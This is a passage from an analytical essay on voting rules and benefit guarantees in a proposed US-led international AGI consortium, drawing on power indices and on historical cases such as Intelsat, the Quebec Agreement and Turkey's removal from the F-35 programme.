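In the last row, only 67 points can be cast and the decision needs 66.7, so each of the eight has a veto. A single sentence about how to count the total could therefore determine whether the United States has complete control of the consortium or every founder has a veto. None of these readings gives outsiders as a group a veto.

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* separates profits from votes more openly. It proposes a company whose shares might carry 1, 10 or 1,000 votes each, with the 1,000-vote shares going to key parties as founder shares. Suppose ordinary investors around the world held 90% of the shares with 1 vote each, citizens of approved countries held 9% with 10 votes each, and the founders held the remaining 1%. The founders would then have about 85% of the votes and the ordinary investors less than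 8%. The proposal gives the numbers of votes per share only as an illustration and says that both profits and votes should ideally be widely distributed.

### The missing consent of the founders

MacAskill's summary also requires at least two-thirds of the founding members to agree to major decisions. With nine founders, that means the United States and five others. He left this condition out of the draft treaty text, which requires only two-thirds of the votes.

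The omission matters most to America's allies. With the condition, any four of them could block a major decision, and the United States could not use Chinese or Indian money to outvote them. The condition would also prevent the United States from acting alone while the 23% was unsold.

But the condition would take power away from the buyers. The United States would always need the other founders, and the two blocs together already have enough votes. Each would have an index of 1/2, and the buyers' index would fall from 1/6 to 0. Outside votes would matter only when one, two or three founders dissented, since four dissenters would be enough to block the decision. The condition is the plan's strongest constraint on Washington, but only the other founders could use it.

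Outsiders' rights would also be easy to remove. Revoking a country's good standing and refusing a country that wants to buy shares are both major decisions, so the American bloc and the other founders could decide which outsiders had votes. With the same two-thirds majority, they could also amend the treaty to lower the threshold or abolish the reserve.

MacAskill does not say whether the board or all the shareholders would vote on major decisions. If the board did, most small buyers and the whole reserve would lose their votes, because board seats require a 1% investment. New Zealand would probably have no seat, and the Netherlands would be close to the 1% line if the founders' shares were proportional to the size of their economies.

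Small members of the IMF deal with this by jointly electing a director who casts all their votes. A consortium could copy this arrangement. But Forethought notes that directors at the World Bank, which works similarly, cannot split their votes. If Kenya disagreed with the rest of its group, its director would have to cast Kenya's votes with the group's.

Finally, the draft has no procedure for determining which decisions are major, and a simple majority vote would leave that to the United States. Deploying a model is on the list of major decisions, but MacAskill does not say whether using it inside the project counts as deployment. He does not list the budget or the start of a training run. A separate clause requires a two-thirds vote to agree a policy on safe development, but he does not specify whether training could continue if the members failed to agree on one.

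### Higher thresholds

A rule that protected outsiders better would also make decisions harder. Posner and Sykes (2014), in *Voting Rules in International Organizations*, write that raising the voting threshold reduces exploitation costs, which fall on outvoted members, but increases decision costs, which arise when members struggle to agree.

The table compares thresholds using the same four blocs, assuming all shares are voted. As a rough measure of deadlock, the last column gives the chance that an American proposal passes if each of the other blocs is equally likely to support or oppose it.

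| Votes required | US index | Other founders | Buyers | Reserve | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Two-thirds | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 0 | 3/4 |
| Three-quarters | 7/12 | 1/12 | 1/4 | 1/12 | 5/8 |
| 77% | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| 80% | 5/12 | 1/12 | 5/12 | 1/12 | 3/8 |
| 90% | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Unanimity | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/8 |

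If a decision requires three-quarters of the votes, the United States and the buyers together have exactly enough. Without the buyers, the United States needs both the other founders and the reserve. Of the 24 orders in which the four groups could join a coalition, the reserve is pivotal in the two where it comes third and the buyers come last. Buyers and non-members together could now block a decision.

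A threshold of 68% would have the same effect as one of 75%, because no combination of blocs falls between the two. It is therefore the smallest change that would help outsiders, adding little more than one point to the threshold, although it would reduce the chance of a decision passing from 3/4 to 5/8.

Raising the threshold further does not always help the poorest countries. At 90%, the reserve is powerless again because the other three blocs have exactly enough votes without it. If the reserve had no votes and were left out of the total, a three-quarters rule would leave the other founders powerless as a bloc. They and the United States would have 67 of 90 points, or 74.4%, so the buyers, possibly led by China, would have a veto. Close American allies would be unlikely to sign such an agreement.

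A power index can also fail to show that a member has a veto. *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (2025) applies the Banzhaf index to the IMF. The index counts the combinations of members in which one member's switch would change the result, and treats every combination as equally likely. The United States has 23.3% of the power at a 50% threshold but only 2.9% at 85%, while Mexico rises from 1.7% to 2.3%. The two are therefore close at 85%, even though the United States has a veto at that threshold and Mexico does not. Their scores are close because a motion needs a nearly complete coalition to pass at 85%, which makes many members critical and spreads the measured power widely.

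Deadlock does more harm in some decisions than in others. If members cannot agree to release a model's weights, they can vote again next month, but they cannot take back weights they have published. A high threshold for release therefore makes sense, but the same threshold for switching off a dangerous system would let the United States keep it running. A consortium could let one-third of the votes impose a pause and require two-thirds to end it. Under MacAskill's shares, buyers and non-members would again fall a third of a percentage point short, so the threshold for imposing a pause would need to be slightly lower, perhaps 30%.

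The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues lets its technical body act in an emergency without waiting for unanimity, and the United States and China can veto the measure afterwards. Each has an index of 1/2 on the Executive Council. If three more states joined with the same veto, each of the five would have an index of 1/5, but any one of them could then overturn an emergency measure.

### Separate majorities

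Another way to protect outsiders is to require their agreement as a group. The International Seabed Authority, which regulates mining of the deep ocean floor, does this in its 36-member council. Forethought describes four chambers: four large consumers of the relevant minerals, four large investors in seabed mining, four exporters and 24 developing countries. A substantive decision needs two-thirds of the council and fails if a majority of any chamber opposes it. Thirteen developing countries can stop a decision, as can three of the four large consumers.

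An AGI consortium could give buyers and non-members a shared chamber. But if that chamber counted votes by shares, the buyers would have 23 of its 33 points and could always outvote the non-members. Poor countries would need a separate chamber or one vote each. Requiring a majority from the founders, the buyers and the non-members, as well as American consent, would mean that all four blocs had to agree. By the rough measure above, only one American proposal in eight would pass.

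The seabed case also gives some evidence about how the United States might respond. The Reagan administration rejected the original rules partly because it thought they gave too little influence to the countries with most at stake. A 1994 agreement changed how the authority made decisions. Wolfrum's *The Decision-Making Process According to Sec. 3 of the Annex* (1995) explains this change as necessary to broaden acceptance of the system. The United States still has not joined. Forethought attributes this to the lack of weighted voting, but that can hardly be the whole explanation, since the Clinton administration signed the agreement but the Senate never approved it.

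O'Neill and Peleg prefer a simpler rule. Each member votes once, and the organisation counts the votes twice, once by country and once by contribution. A motion needs a majority in both counts. They found the method in a dispute that a Moravian congregation brought to Rabbi Menahem Mendel Krochmal in the seventeenth century. Forty of its 45 members wanted one candidate for a post, but the other five paid 60% of the contributions. Krochmal upheld the old rule that a candidate needed a majority of both members and contributions.

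Suppose a consortium had nine founders, 20 buyer countries and 120 non-members, each with one vote. A majority of them would be 75. Even if all 29 members agreed, they would need the votes of 46 non-members. In principle this is a strong block, though Washington could look for the 46 countries that asked for the least in return. If only members voted, a majority would be 15, so the nine founders would need six buyers and could ignore the non-members.

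The double count would also resist the erosion of voting power that has weakened small countries elsewhere. Many organisations give each member some basic votes and add more for its contributions. As contributions grow, a fixed number of basic votes becomes a smaller share of the total. O'Neill and Peleg report that basic votes at the Inter-American Development Bank fell from 3% of the total to 0.07%. MacAskill's reserve avoids this as long as it stays at 10% when the consortium issues new shares.

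The United States has accepted double majorities before. Decisions at the Global Environment Facility, which funds environmental projects in poorer countries, need the support of 60% of members and of donors who provide 60% of contributions. But the United States loses very little when a grant is wrongly blocked. It would be much less willing to let 75 countries stop it from deploying a system that its generals wanted.

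Quadratic voting, which Posner and Sykes favour in theory, lets members buy extra votes at a total price that rises with the square of the number bought. One vote costs 1 unit and ten votes cost 100, so ten countries that bought one vote each would match a country that paid ten times their combined total. Small countries could concentrate on the few decisions that affected them most, but they would still need money, and the dominant founder would have far more of it. Posner and Sykes expect that the method may be too unusual for governments to adopt soon.

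### A veto on a few subjects

Non-members might do better to ask for a narrow group veto over changes to the reserve, the loss of good standing and the use of the consortium's AI against their sovereignty. A majority of them would have to invoke it, so no single country could hold up the project or sell its veto. Most of the consortium's work would continue under the ordinary rules.

According to Forethought, organisations usually apply their strictest voting rules to money, security or amendments. At ITER, the international fusion project, the European Union has about 46% of the votes and the other six members have about 9% each, but the budget, new members and amendments need unanimity. The EU accepted that any other member could block it on those subjects, though an experimental reactor gives it no military advantage over them.

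A veto over good standing and amendments seems the most realistic request. It would protect countries from losing their votes and dividends for opposing the founders, and the United States would give up little that it needs day to day. A veto over military use would be worth more to excluded states, and the United States would resist it harder for the same reason. The United States might agree in general terms but keep the right to decide what counted as a violation of sovereignty.

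States that expect to be outvoted can also ask for a right to leave. Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans studied international organisations created between 1945 and 2014 and found that exit clauses were more common where members could be outvoted. They interpret the clauses as insurance for weak states against later changes in policy. MacAskill's draft has no exit clause. The United States would lose little by adding one, but the clause would do little for a country that had already given up its own frontier training.

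## How the United States treated partners' rights in satellites, atomic weapons and the F-35

Rules restrain a dominant founder only if it follows them when they are inconvenient. The United States has led several technology projects in which other countries had rights, and three of them resemble an AGI consortium in different ways. Intelsat, the satellite organisation that gave MacAskill's plan its name, had weighted votes. A wartime agreement gave Britain a veto over the use of the atomic bomb. Turkey helped pay for the F-35 fighter and made parts for it.

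### Intelsat's first rules

At the start of 1964 the United States was the only country that had launched a communications satellite, and it could have built a global system alone. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) attributes the US decision to share a system mainly to the Cold War. The government wanted a quick success in space and more influence in developing countries. It also wanted to stop the telephone company AT&T from building a monopoly that would mostly serve rich countries. In 1962 Congress authorised a private company, COMSAT, to build the system with foreign partners.

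Developing countries had no part in the founding talks, although winning them over was one of the aims. Within a month of the 1962 law, American officials had decided to exclude them and the United Nations, because they expected both to favour one vote per country. The officials insisted on including Canada, Japan and Australia as a counterweight to Europe. The Europeans bargained as a bloc, which COMSAT disliked. When the State Department proposed separate talks in March 1964, the Europeans replied that they were "determined to negotiate in common", according to papers in the department's *Energy, Diplomacy, and Global Issues*.

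The interim agreement of August 1964 gave each member votes in proportion to its expected use of the system. *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (Her Majesty's Stationery Office, 1966) lists 61% of the votes for COMSAT, 30.5% for the European members together, and 8.5% for Canada, Australia and Japan together. COMSAT also managed the system and had enough votes to decide ordinary questions alone.

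Fourteen kinds of decision needed 12.5 points in addition to the American vote. They included the type of satellite, the budget, large contracts and the price of using the system. Even with the support of all three non-European partners, who had 8.5 points between them, the United States needed at least four from Europe. The Europeans could therefore block these decisions by voting together, but not if Britain, France or West Germany sided with the United States and the non-European partners.

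For some decisions about the first global system, such as the choice of satellite, the requirement fell to 8.5 points after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly that many, so with their support the United States could override a united European veto once the 60 days had passed.

The agreement limited later members to a combined 17% of the votes. Every founder would give up the same proportion of its votes to make room, which kept the American share above 50.5%, so later members could never outvote the United States. If they took the full 17%, however, they could supply the 12.5 points the United States needed without any help from the other founders, allowing it to outvote Europe.

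When American and Soviet officials met in Geneva in June 1964, the Soviets called the terms for later members discriminatory. The Americans replied that the country that pioneered the technology would inevitably have the main influence in the early years. Forethought notes that the governing committee later made most of its decisions unanimously, but this is weak evidence on whether other members could restrain the United States.

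### The terms of 1973

The 1964 agreement was temporary, and its members had promised to negotiate a permanent one. Talks opened in February 1969 and took 27 months. The new agreement came into force on 12 February 1973, three years after the target date.

The United Nations' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981) barred any member of the board of governors from casting more than 40% of the votes, however much its country used the system, and divided any excess equally among the other governors. A substantive decision needed either two-thirds of the votes, from at least four governors, or the support of all but three governors, regardless of how many votes each governor held.

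The second way ended the American veto. On a board of 20, any 17 governors could overrule the United States, so it would need three allies to block a decision.

| | Intelsat from 1964 | Intelsat from 1973 | MacAskill's AGI plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| American share of the votes | 61%, never below 50.5% | At most 40% | 52% |
| Ordinary decisions | The United States alone | Two-thirds of the votes, or all governors but three | The United States alone |
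| Major decisions | The United States plus 12.5 points, or 8.5 on some after 60 days | The same as for ordinary decisions | The United States plus 14.7 points |
| American veto | Yes | No | Yes |

MacAskill's plan is much closer to the first version of Intelsat than to the second, permanent one. Unlike the plan, the permanent Intelsat also specified who decided whether a question was substantive. The chairman of the board did, but two-thirds of the governors present, with one vote each, could overrule the chairman.

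Smaller countries gained representation too. Any five members from the same region could share a governor even if they had invested very little, though no region could have more than two such governors. Every state also had one vote in a new Assembly of Parties.

The assembly began as an American idea. In the White House memo *INTELSAT Conference* (1968), the director of the Office of Telecommunications Management wrote that it would help small members without a seat on the board to "develop some sense of participation". A critic would use almost the same words to describe the assembly as a means of legitimation. The director also warned that the assembly might become too powerful if governments attended instead of telecommunications companies and agencies, and recommended that COMSAT vote to keep governments out.

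Governments became the assembly's members against Washington's wishes. But the board, which ran the system, only had to give the assembly's resolutions "due and proper consideration".

COMSAT stayed on as manager for up to six years under contract. A director general then took over, with instructions to contract out as much technical work as practicable.

### Why the United States gave up its majority

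The promise to renegotiate explains why the talks took place, but not why the United States conceded so much in them. The 1964 agreement required a report by January 1969 and a conference within three months. It also provided that every member should be able to contribute to general policy, but did not specify how many votes each should have. The old rules stayed in force until new ones replaced them, so the United States would have kept its majority if the talks had failed. The new agreement also needed approval from members holding two-thirds of the old votes, so it could not take effect without U.S. approval.

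American officials had considered the promise a worthwhile concession. A February 1964 position paper, published by the State Department, predicted that American bargaining power would be "at its peak during the early years" and that the Europeans would demand assurances about the later organisation in return for letting COMSAT manage the first one.

The United States also needed things from other countries. Governments allocated radio frequencies at conferences where each country had one vote, and each government had to build ground stations or let someone else build them. Poor countries could therefore affect the project without space technology. But the United States had needed the same things in 1964, when it got much better terms, so the need alone cannot explain the change.

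The issue may have become more pressing as the system grew. In *Interview with Abbott Washburn* (Seavey, 1985), Washburn, who led the American delegation from the end of 1969, said that Intelsat had 69 members when the talks began and 79 when they ended. He thought COMSAT's managers accepted the change because they saw it as inevitable. American use of the system would keep growing, but more slowly than other countries' use, so the American share would shrink anyway.

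This explanation is incomplete. Under the 1964 rules, the limit on later members would have protected the American majority no matter how much other members used the system. The American share would fall below half only if Washington first agreed that votes should follow actual use. Washburn was also describing his own negotiation 14 years after it took place. He remembered that COMSAT's chairman, James McCormick, had taken the result as something of a personal defeat.

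Europe's growing technical ability best explains some of the concessions. The 1964 agreement had promised to spread contracts roughly in proportion to votes, but only when competing bids were comparable in quality, price and timing. Companies outside the United States won nothing on the first generation of satellites, 3% on the second and 6% on the third, according to the CIA's *The Symphonie Communications Satellite Program* (1970). On the fourth they won between 28% and 37%. Their governments had started with 39% of the votes, but the companies got very little work until they could compete.

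The CIA also credited pressure from the backers of a Franco-German satellite, and from other West European countries and Japan, for a change in the rules on regional systems. The United States had wanted Intelsat to be the only international system, but by late 1970 members had agreed to allow regional ones that would not interfere with it technically or do it significant economic harm.

Krasner, in *Global Communications and National Power*, concludes that relative bargaining power mainly decided such disputes over telecommunications. Levy (1975), in *INTELSAT*, attributes the organisation's form to the interplay of technology and politics. Both explanations fit what happened, but the promise probably also contributed to the cap on American votes, because it forced Washington to reopen the question when 69 countries had a reason to press for more influence.

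Intelsat therefore came fairly close to constraining the United States, which gave up a veto and a management role it had wanted to keep. The loss was limited, though, because its armed forces did not depend on the system. In 1964 the Pentagon had wanted to reserve about half of the system for government use. Sweden and Austria reportedly said they could not join on those terms, and some members of Congress objected for other reasons. The Pentagon ended up with its own satellites. A partner that kept military work out of an AGI consortium might similarly find that Washington did that work elsewhere.

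### Control of the rockets

The United States could safely give up votes partly because it still controlled the launches. France and West Germany discovered how much control of launches mattered when they agreed in June 1967 to build two communications satellites called Symphonie. They wanted to catch up with American technology and avoid a minor role in Intelsat. The satellites would connect Europe with Africa and parts of the Americas.

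A month later, President Lyndon Johnson approved a revised policy on helping foreign satellite programmes, which the White House sent to government agencies. *Policy Concerning U.S. Assistance in the Development of Foreign Communications Satellite Capabilities* (Rostow, 1967) allowed the United States to refuse both technology and launches for satellites, even experimental ones, that did not fit the idea of a single global system. Officials did not have to accept the applicant's account of a satellite's purpose. The policy cited the commitments in the 1964 agreement, so Washington was using a treaty its partners had signed to justify refusing them help.

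The Office of Telecommunications Management noted that no country could set up a regional system without a launch, and that launches were the one area where the United States could protect Intelsat. It advised against promising Canada a launch for a purely domestic satellite before the 1969 conference, because France would ask for the same treatment.

Europe was trying to build its own rocket through the European Launcher Development Organisation. In 1966 the United States offered to help, partly to make the project more attractive to Europeans. But *Policy Concerning US Cooperation with the European Launcher Development Organization (ELDO)* (Rostow, 1966) made the offer subject to American policies on satellites and missiles. By 1971 Washington preferred that Europe give up its rocket and put the money into the American space programme, and would offer launches in return.

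The United States tightened the terms of that offer within a few months. In October 1970 it had said it would launch a European satellite unless Intelsat found against it, however the Americans voted. In January 1971 Johnson decided, in *Letter From the Under Secretary of State for Political Affairs (Johnson)*, that a proposal should count as rejected unless two-thirds of the assembly supported it.

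If 79 states voted, ending the guarantee under the October terms would have taken 53 votes against the satellite. Under the January terms, it would be enough for 27 states not to support it. In a letter to the president of COMSAT, which stood to lose business to a European system, Johnson saw only "the remotest possibility" that a proposal could win two-thirds of the votes if the United States opposed it. Johnson told him that he had used the company's own wording with slight changes.

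After European governments cancelled their rocket in 1973, NASA launched the two French-West German Symphonie satellites in December 1974 and August 1975. According to Inventing Europe's *The unfinished Symphonie*, NASA's contract allowed only experimental and humanitarian use. France and West Germany had votes in Intelsat, and its new rules permitted regional systems, but the two countries could not sell telephone calls through the satellites.

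Europe then developed Ariane, which first flew in December 1979, and a European regional system launched its first satellite in 1983. The American restrictions gave Europe a strong reason to build Ariane, though France also wanted its own rocket for prestige and industrial policy. The restrictions delayed a competitor for about a decade but also encouraged it to stop depending on the United States. Countries in an AGI consortium might not have twelve years to replace whatever the United States refused them.

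The United States later benefited from the weakness of Intelsat's rules on competing systems. Washburn pointed out to Seavey that the assembly's findings on such systems were only recommendations. When the government began to allow American companies to compete with Intelsat in the 1980s, it could ignore an unfavourable finding without penalty.

### Britain's consent to the atomic bomb

Britain had a stronger right on paper than any country in Intelsat. In the *Quebec Agreement*, Churchill and Roosevelt promised that neither country would use the atomic bomb against anyone else "without each other's consent". They also promised never to use it against each other and to give no information to third parties unless both agreed. They signed it on 19 August 1943, according to the State Department's *Agreement between the United States and the United Kingdom governing collaboration*.

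British scientists helped convince the Americans in 1941 that a bomb was possible. By 1943 the American project was much larger, and its leaders had sharply cut the information they shared with Britain. Churchill needed the agreement more than Roosevelt did, so he let the American president decide what share of any postwar commercial benefits would be fair to Britain.

On 4 July 1945, twelve days before the first atomic test, Field Marshal Henry Maitland Wilson told the joint committee overseeing the project that Britain agreed to the use of the bomb against Japan. Washington had followed the procedure but gave up nothing by doing so. Churchill later wrote that whether to use the bomb had never been an issue. Nobody knows what President Truman would have done if Britain had refused.

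The rest of the partnership ended soon after the war. In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed to continue full cooperation after Japan's defeat, and in November 1945 Truman and the new British prime minister, Clement Attlee, endorsed "full and effective cooperation". In August 1946 Truman signed the McMahon Act, which stopped the United States from sharing atomic secrets with any foreign country, including Britain.

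Congress had passed the act without seeing the wartime agreements. Roosevelt's copy of the 1944 agreement was missing because somebody had filed it with his naval papers. Senator Brien McMahon reportedly told Churchill years later that the act would have been different if Congress had known about the agreements. If the founders of an AGI consortium kept the partners' rights as secret as the model weights, a legislature could likewise abolish those rights without knowing they existed.

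Britain formally kept its right to consent until January 1948. Leading senators had learned of it in 1947 and were horrified that a foreign government could veto the use of American weapons. Britain still had some leverage, because it was entitled to half the uranium the two countries bought from the Belgian Congo. But it also badly needed American economic aid, which Congress was about to debate.

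In the deal that followed, Britain gave up its right to consent. It also let the United States take all the Congo's uranium for two years, and so lost much of the leverage that might have helped it regain a veto. In return, it got back some technical cooperation, which did little to help it build a bomb.

Britain missed its veto over American use of the atomic bomb within three years of losing it. In November 1950 Truman told reporters that using the bomb in Korea was under active consideration. Attlee flew to Washington to ask for a promise of consultation, but the joint statement recorded only Truman's wish to keep him informed. Truman might have ignored a written veto, but Attlee could at least have invoked it.

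Britain did better where it controlled something physical. American bombers had bases there, and in January 1952 the two governments announced that using those bases in an emergency would be "a matter for joint decision". This was much narrower than the right of 1943, because it did not cover bombers that took off from anywhere else, but Britain could obstruct the use of airfields on its own territory.

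Meanwhile Britain built its own weapons. Ministers approved the project in January 1947, and Britain tested an atomic bomb in October 1952 and a powerful hydrogen bomb in November 1957. In 1958 Congress changed the law so that the United States could share weapons information with allies that had made "substantial progress" on their own. Only Britain met that condition. That July the two governments signed a new agreement that gave Britain access to American designs and materials.

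The new law made technical ability an explicit condition of help, so Britain's weapons clearly mattered. There were also other reasons for the change. The Soviet Union's launch of the first satellite in October 1957 had frightened American officials, who wanted more from their allies, and President Eisenhower had disliked the ban for years. But the Soviet satellite does not explain why Britain received this help and other allies did not.

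Britain had gained a great deal of technology, but the 1958 agreement did not restore its veto, so the United States could use its own bombs without British consent. An excluded state that built a good AI model might likewise win access to the consortium's technology but have no control over how the dominant founder used it.

### Turkey and the F-35

Turkey joined the development of the F-35 in 2002 as one of eight foreign partners. It invested more than $1 billion and planned to buy 100 aircraft. Turkish companies made more than 900 parts for the programme, including sections of the fuselage, and were the only suppliers of some. The partners normally made joint decisions by consensus, though the United States led the programme and the American company Lockheed Martin built the aircraft.

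In 2017 Turkey agreed to buy the S-400, a Russian air-defence system designed to find and shoot down aircraft like the F-35. American officials objected that operating the S-400 alongside the F-35, with Russian technicians involved, could show Russia how to detect the aircraft. They warned Turkey for two years that it could not have both, and offered it American Patriot missiles instead. The first Russian equipment arrived on 12 July 2019. Five days later, the White House announced that Turkey could no longer take part in the F-35 programme.

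This was a serious reason, because a leak could have endangered pilots from every country that flew the F-35, and Turkey had gone ahead knowing the likely result. The Turkish government replied that Washington had never offered the Patriots on acceptable terms. Turkey had proposed a joint technical study of the risk, without success, and it argued that nothing in the partners' agreement allowed the United States to expel it.

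The aircraft that Lockheed Martin had already built for Turkey stayed in the United States. Turkey's role as a supplier did not keep it in the programme, because the Pentagon could move the work elsewhere for an estimated $500–600 million, less than 0.2% of a purchase programme expected to cost more than $400 billion. The Pentagon had hoped to stop using Turkish parts by March 2020, but replacing the suppliers took longer than planned. It let existing contracts continue into 2022, which gave Turkey's factories some extra orders.

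The other partners did not prevent Turkey's removal from the F-35 programme. In 2021 they and the United States replaced the programme's original memorandum with a new one that left Turkey out. MacAskill's plan would allow something similar, since a two-thirds vote could end a country's good standing.

Security would also be the obvious reason for removing a member from an AGI consortium. A government that bought Chinese equipment for its data centres might put the weights at risk, or Washington might claim a risk that did not exist. Nobody disputed that Turkey had bought the missiles, but the evidence against a consortium member would probably come from American intelligence agencies, and the accused country might never see it.

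### Comparing the three projects

The table separates the periods in which a partner's rights or importance changed.

| Project and period | The partner's right | What the United States needed from it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat, 1964–73 | Minority votes and a promise of new terms | Frequencies, ground stations and customers | The United States accepted a 40% cap and gave up management |
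| Symphonie, 1967–75 | Votes in Intelsat, and later permission for regional systems | Very little for this project | NASA launched the satellites but barred commercial use |
| Atomic bomb, 1943–45 | Consent before use | Scientists and uranium | Britain agreed to a use it already supported |
| Atomic bomb, 1946–48 | Consent and promised cooperation | Uranium | Congress ended sharing, and Britain gave up its consent |
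| Atomic partnership, 1958 | No general veto | A capable nuclear ally and its bases | Sharing resumed without the veto |
| F-35, 2019 | A partner's place, paid for with investment | Parts that others could make | The United States removed Turkey |

Partners generally did better when the United States needed something from them, as bargaining theory would predict, but there were exceptions. In 1946 the United States still wanted uranium that Britain had a claim to, yet Congress cut off Britain's access to atomic information. In Intelsat, the United States gave up more than its partners could easily have forced it to.

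This section covers these projects because they resemble an AGI consortium, and it includes the F-35 partly because one partner's removal was so public, so they are not a random sample. The other seven foreign partners stayed in the F-35 program. The American record would look much better if we counted partners rather than disputes, though none of those seven bought an S-400, so their rights were not tested in the same way. Other cases, such as the nuclear fuel that the United States promised India, could change that assessment again.

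Even so, a few cases can disprove a sweeping claim. Intelsat shows that a dominant founder will sometimes give up a majority that the rules allowed it to keep. The *Quebec Agreement* shows that a signed veto can disappear within five years. We can't infer from these cases how often either result occurs.

The cases also cannot show which cause mattered, because several changed together. By 1970 Intelsat had many more members, European companies had become better at building satellites, and the promised talks were under way. The stakes also differed between cases. The United States accepted a lasting limit on its votes over telephone and television links, but not over its most powerful weapon. The stakes with AGI would probably be closer to those with the weapon, but one example of each is too few to show that the stakes explain the different outcomes.

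A fairer test of a right is to compare two partners that contributed similar things, only one of which had the right. Britain and Canada come close to this. Canada contributed uranium and scientists to the bomb and had a seat on the joint committee, but the *Quebec Agreement* gave it no veto, as it did Britain. The McMahon Act cut off both countries, so Britain's veto did not protect its access. However, Canada never tried to build its own bomb, so we can learn little from the comparison about the years after 1946.

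The developing countries that Washington kept out of the Intelsat talks are the best match for today's excluded states. They had no rockets and made no satellites, but within nine years they had votes in an assembly and could share seats on the board. They could offer customers, sites for ground stations and votes on radio frequencies, all of which a global telephone system needed. An AGI consortium would also want customers, but it could train and run its models without facilities in countries such as Kenya.

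## Whether promised benefits would survive the founder's success

A country with nothing the consortium needs would probably stay a non-member and rely on a benefit guarantee. It would care less about the voting rules than about whether the founder still honored the guarantee after getting AGI.

Some arguments for such guarantees do not depend on bargaining power. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, argue that everyone is entitled to benefit materially from advanced technology, including people who did not directly contribute to it. They keep this entitlement separate from any right to a say in governing the technology. They concede that one of their five arguments, based on human rights, loses its force once people's basic needs are met.

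Forethought gives mainly practical reasons for the benefits in MacAskill's plan, such as discouraging other countries from stealing the model weights or cutting corners on safety to catch up. MacAskill adds that sharing is fairer. But a founder whose own systems could stop thieves and attackers would no longer have the practical reason to share the benefits.

### The terms for non-members

The draft treaty makes five promises to non-members in good standing, and leaves a good deal open in each.

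| Promise | What the draft leaves open |
|---|---|
| A fraction of the profits | Who sets the prices and costs that determine the profit |
| The right to buy access to selected models | Which models, and at what price |
| Trade in products developed with AI | Whether members may still tax or restrict some of them |
| No use of AI to violate a country's sovereignty or persecute people on its soil | Who decides whether a violation has happened |
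| A fair share of newly valuable resources | Which resources, and what is fair |

MacAskill's summary offers "cheap" access, but the draft text only lets countries buy it, without guaranteeing a low price. The consortium's profits could also be small. If pricing is an ordinary decision, the United States could use its majority to sell the models to American companies at cost. Those companies would then make the money, and non-members would receive almost nothing, even if they got their full share of the consortium's profits and no one broke the treaty.

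To be in good standing, a country must verifiably not have tried to train a model using more than 10²⁷ calculations without permission. It must also not have carried out cyberattacks or "other aggressive action" against members. The consortium can change the computing threshold. The draft does not define aggressive action, so a member might claim that a ban on its AI products counts.

The consortium also decides whether a country has passed these tests. The founders have just enough votes to make that decision, and the draft provides no hearing or appeal. A country that lost its standing would lose its AI-related trade and, on a literal reading, the promise to respect its sovereignty, because the draft lists that promise among the benefits of good standing.

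Non-members have some protection as a group. The plan reserves a fixed 10% of the shares for them, so the founders would save no money by expelling one country. But its portion would go to the other non-members, so they would have a reason not to object. If 120 countries with five billion people shared the reserve, a country with 1.4 billion of those people would hold about 1.4% of all the shares. Expelling it would increase the others' holdings by about a sixth.

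To reduce the reserve itself, the founders would have to amend the treaty, which needs the same two-thirds majority, or wait for it to be replaced. The treaty is interim, and definitive terms must replace it within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. Nothing in the draft requires those terms to include any of the five promises.

### Promises from a state that is getting stronger

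A government can make these promises sincerely and still break them later. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon explains why two states may fight even though both would prefer a peaceful deal. Suppose state A would have a 50% chance of winning a war against state B this year and an 80% chance next year. A would gladly promise not to use its extra strength to demand more. But next year it could do so anyway, B would have to give way, and no court could hold A to its word. B therefore cannot rely on the promise even if it understands A's intentions perfectly.

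Fearon sees this problem in 1914. Russia was growing stronger, and its leaders might have wanted to promise not to push so hard in the Balkans that they endangered Austria-Hungary. Nobody could have enforced such a promise, so it was not worth proposing.

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) shows that if both sides care enough about the future, a declining state will fight when its rival's chance of winning is about to rise by more than *d*/(1 − *d*), where *d* is the fraction of what they are dividing that war would destroy. If war would destroy 20%, the rise must exceed 25 percentage points. If war would destroy half, no rise is large enough.

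The danger of war gives a rising state a reason to limit its own strength, for example by transferring part of the source of that strength to its rival. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to AI and finds a significant risk of pre-emptive war. China could plausibly threaten such a war, but most excluded states could not, so the founder could break its promises to them without risking one.

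Giving up frontier training makes the problem worse because it weakens the country that does so. In 1939 Stalin wanted some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, apparently to defend Leningrad. Finland refused, largely because its leaders believed he would use the islands to press for more, and the Soviet Union invaded. A country with a promising AI industry might be similarly reluctant to stop its training runs in return for a dividend.

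An excluded state that cannot fight can still stop cooperating. Suppose the founder gives up 5 a year by sharing and gains 20 a year from other countries' cooperation, such as open markets and help against theft. If it keeps its promise, it gains 15 every year. If it breaks the promise, it gains 20 this year and nothing afterwards, because the others stop cooperating.

Let δ be the value that the founder puts on next year relative to this year. Keeping the promise is worth 15/(1 − δ) in total, which is at least as much as the 20 from breaking it if δ is 25% or more. Even a very short-sighted government would therefore keep its word. More generally, the founder keeps its promise if δ is at least 5 divided by the value of cooperation.

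| Yearly value of others' cooperation | Lowest δ at which the founder keeps its promise |
|---|---|
| 20 | 25% |
| 10 | 50% |
| 6 | 83% |
| 4 | None |

If AGI reduces the value of cooperation to 4, the founder loses 1 each year by sharing, and no degree of patience makes sharing worthwhile. AGI could have this effect by doing the work of foreign researchers and replacing foreign suppliers.

If everyone knew when AGI would arrive, the arrangement could collapse immediately. In the last year before AGI, the founder would have no future cooperation to protect, so it would not provide the promised benefits. The others would foresee this and stop cooperating that year, which would remove the founder's reason to provide benefits the year before, and so on back to the present.

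Governments are unlikely to know in advance when AGI will arrive, however. If the founder thinks there is a chance *q* that AGI will arrive within a year, it keeps its promise as long as δ(1 − *q*) is at least 25%. If δ is 90%, it keeps paying until *q* passes about 72%. Non-members might therefore receive every payment on time for years and then receive nothing.

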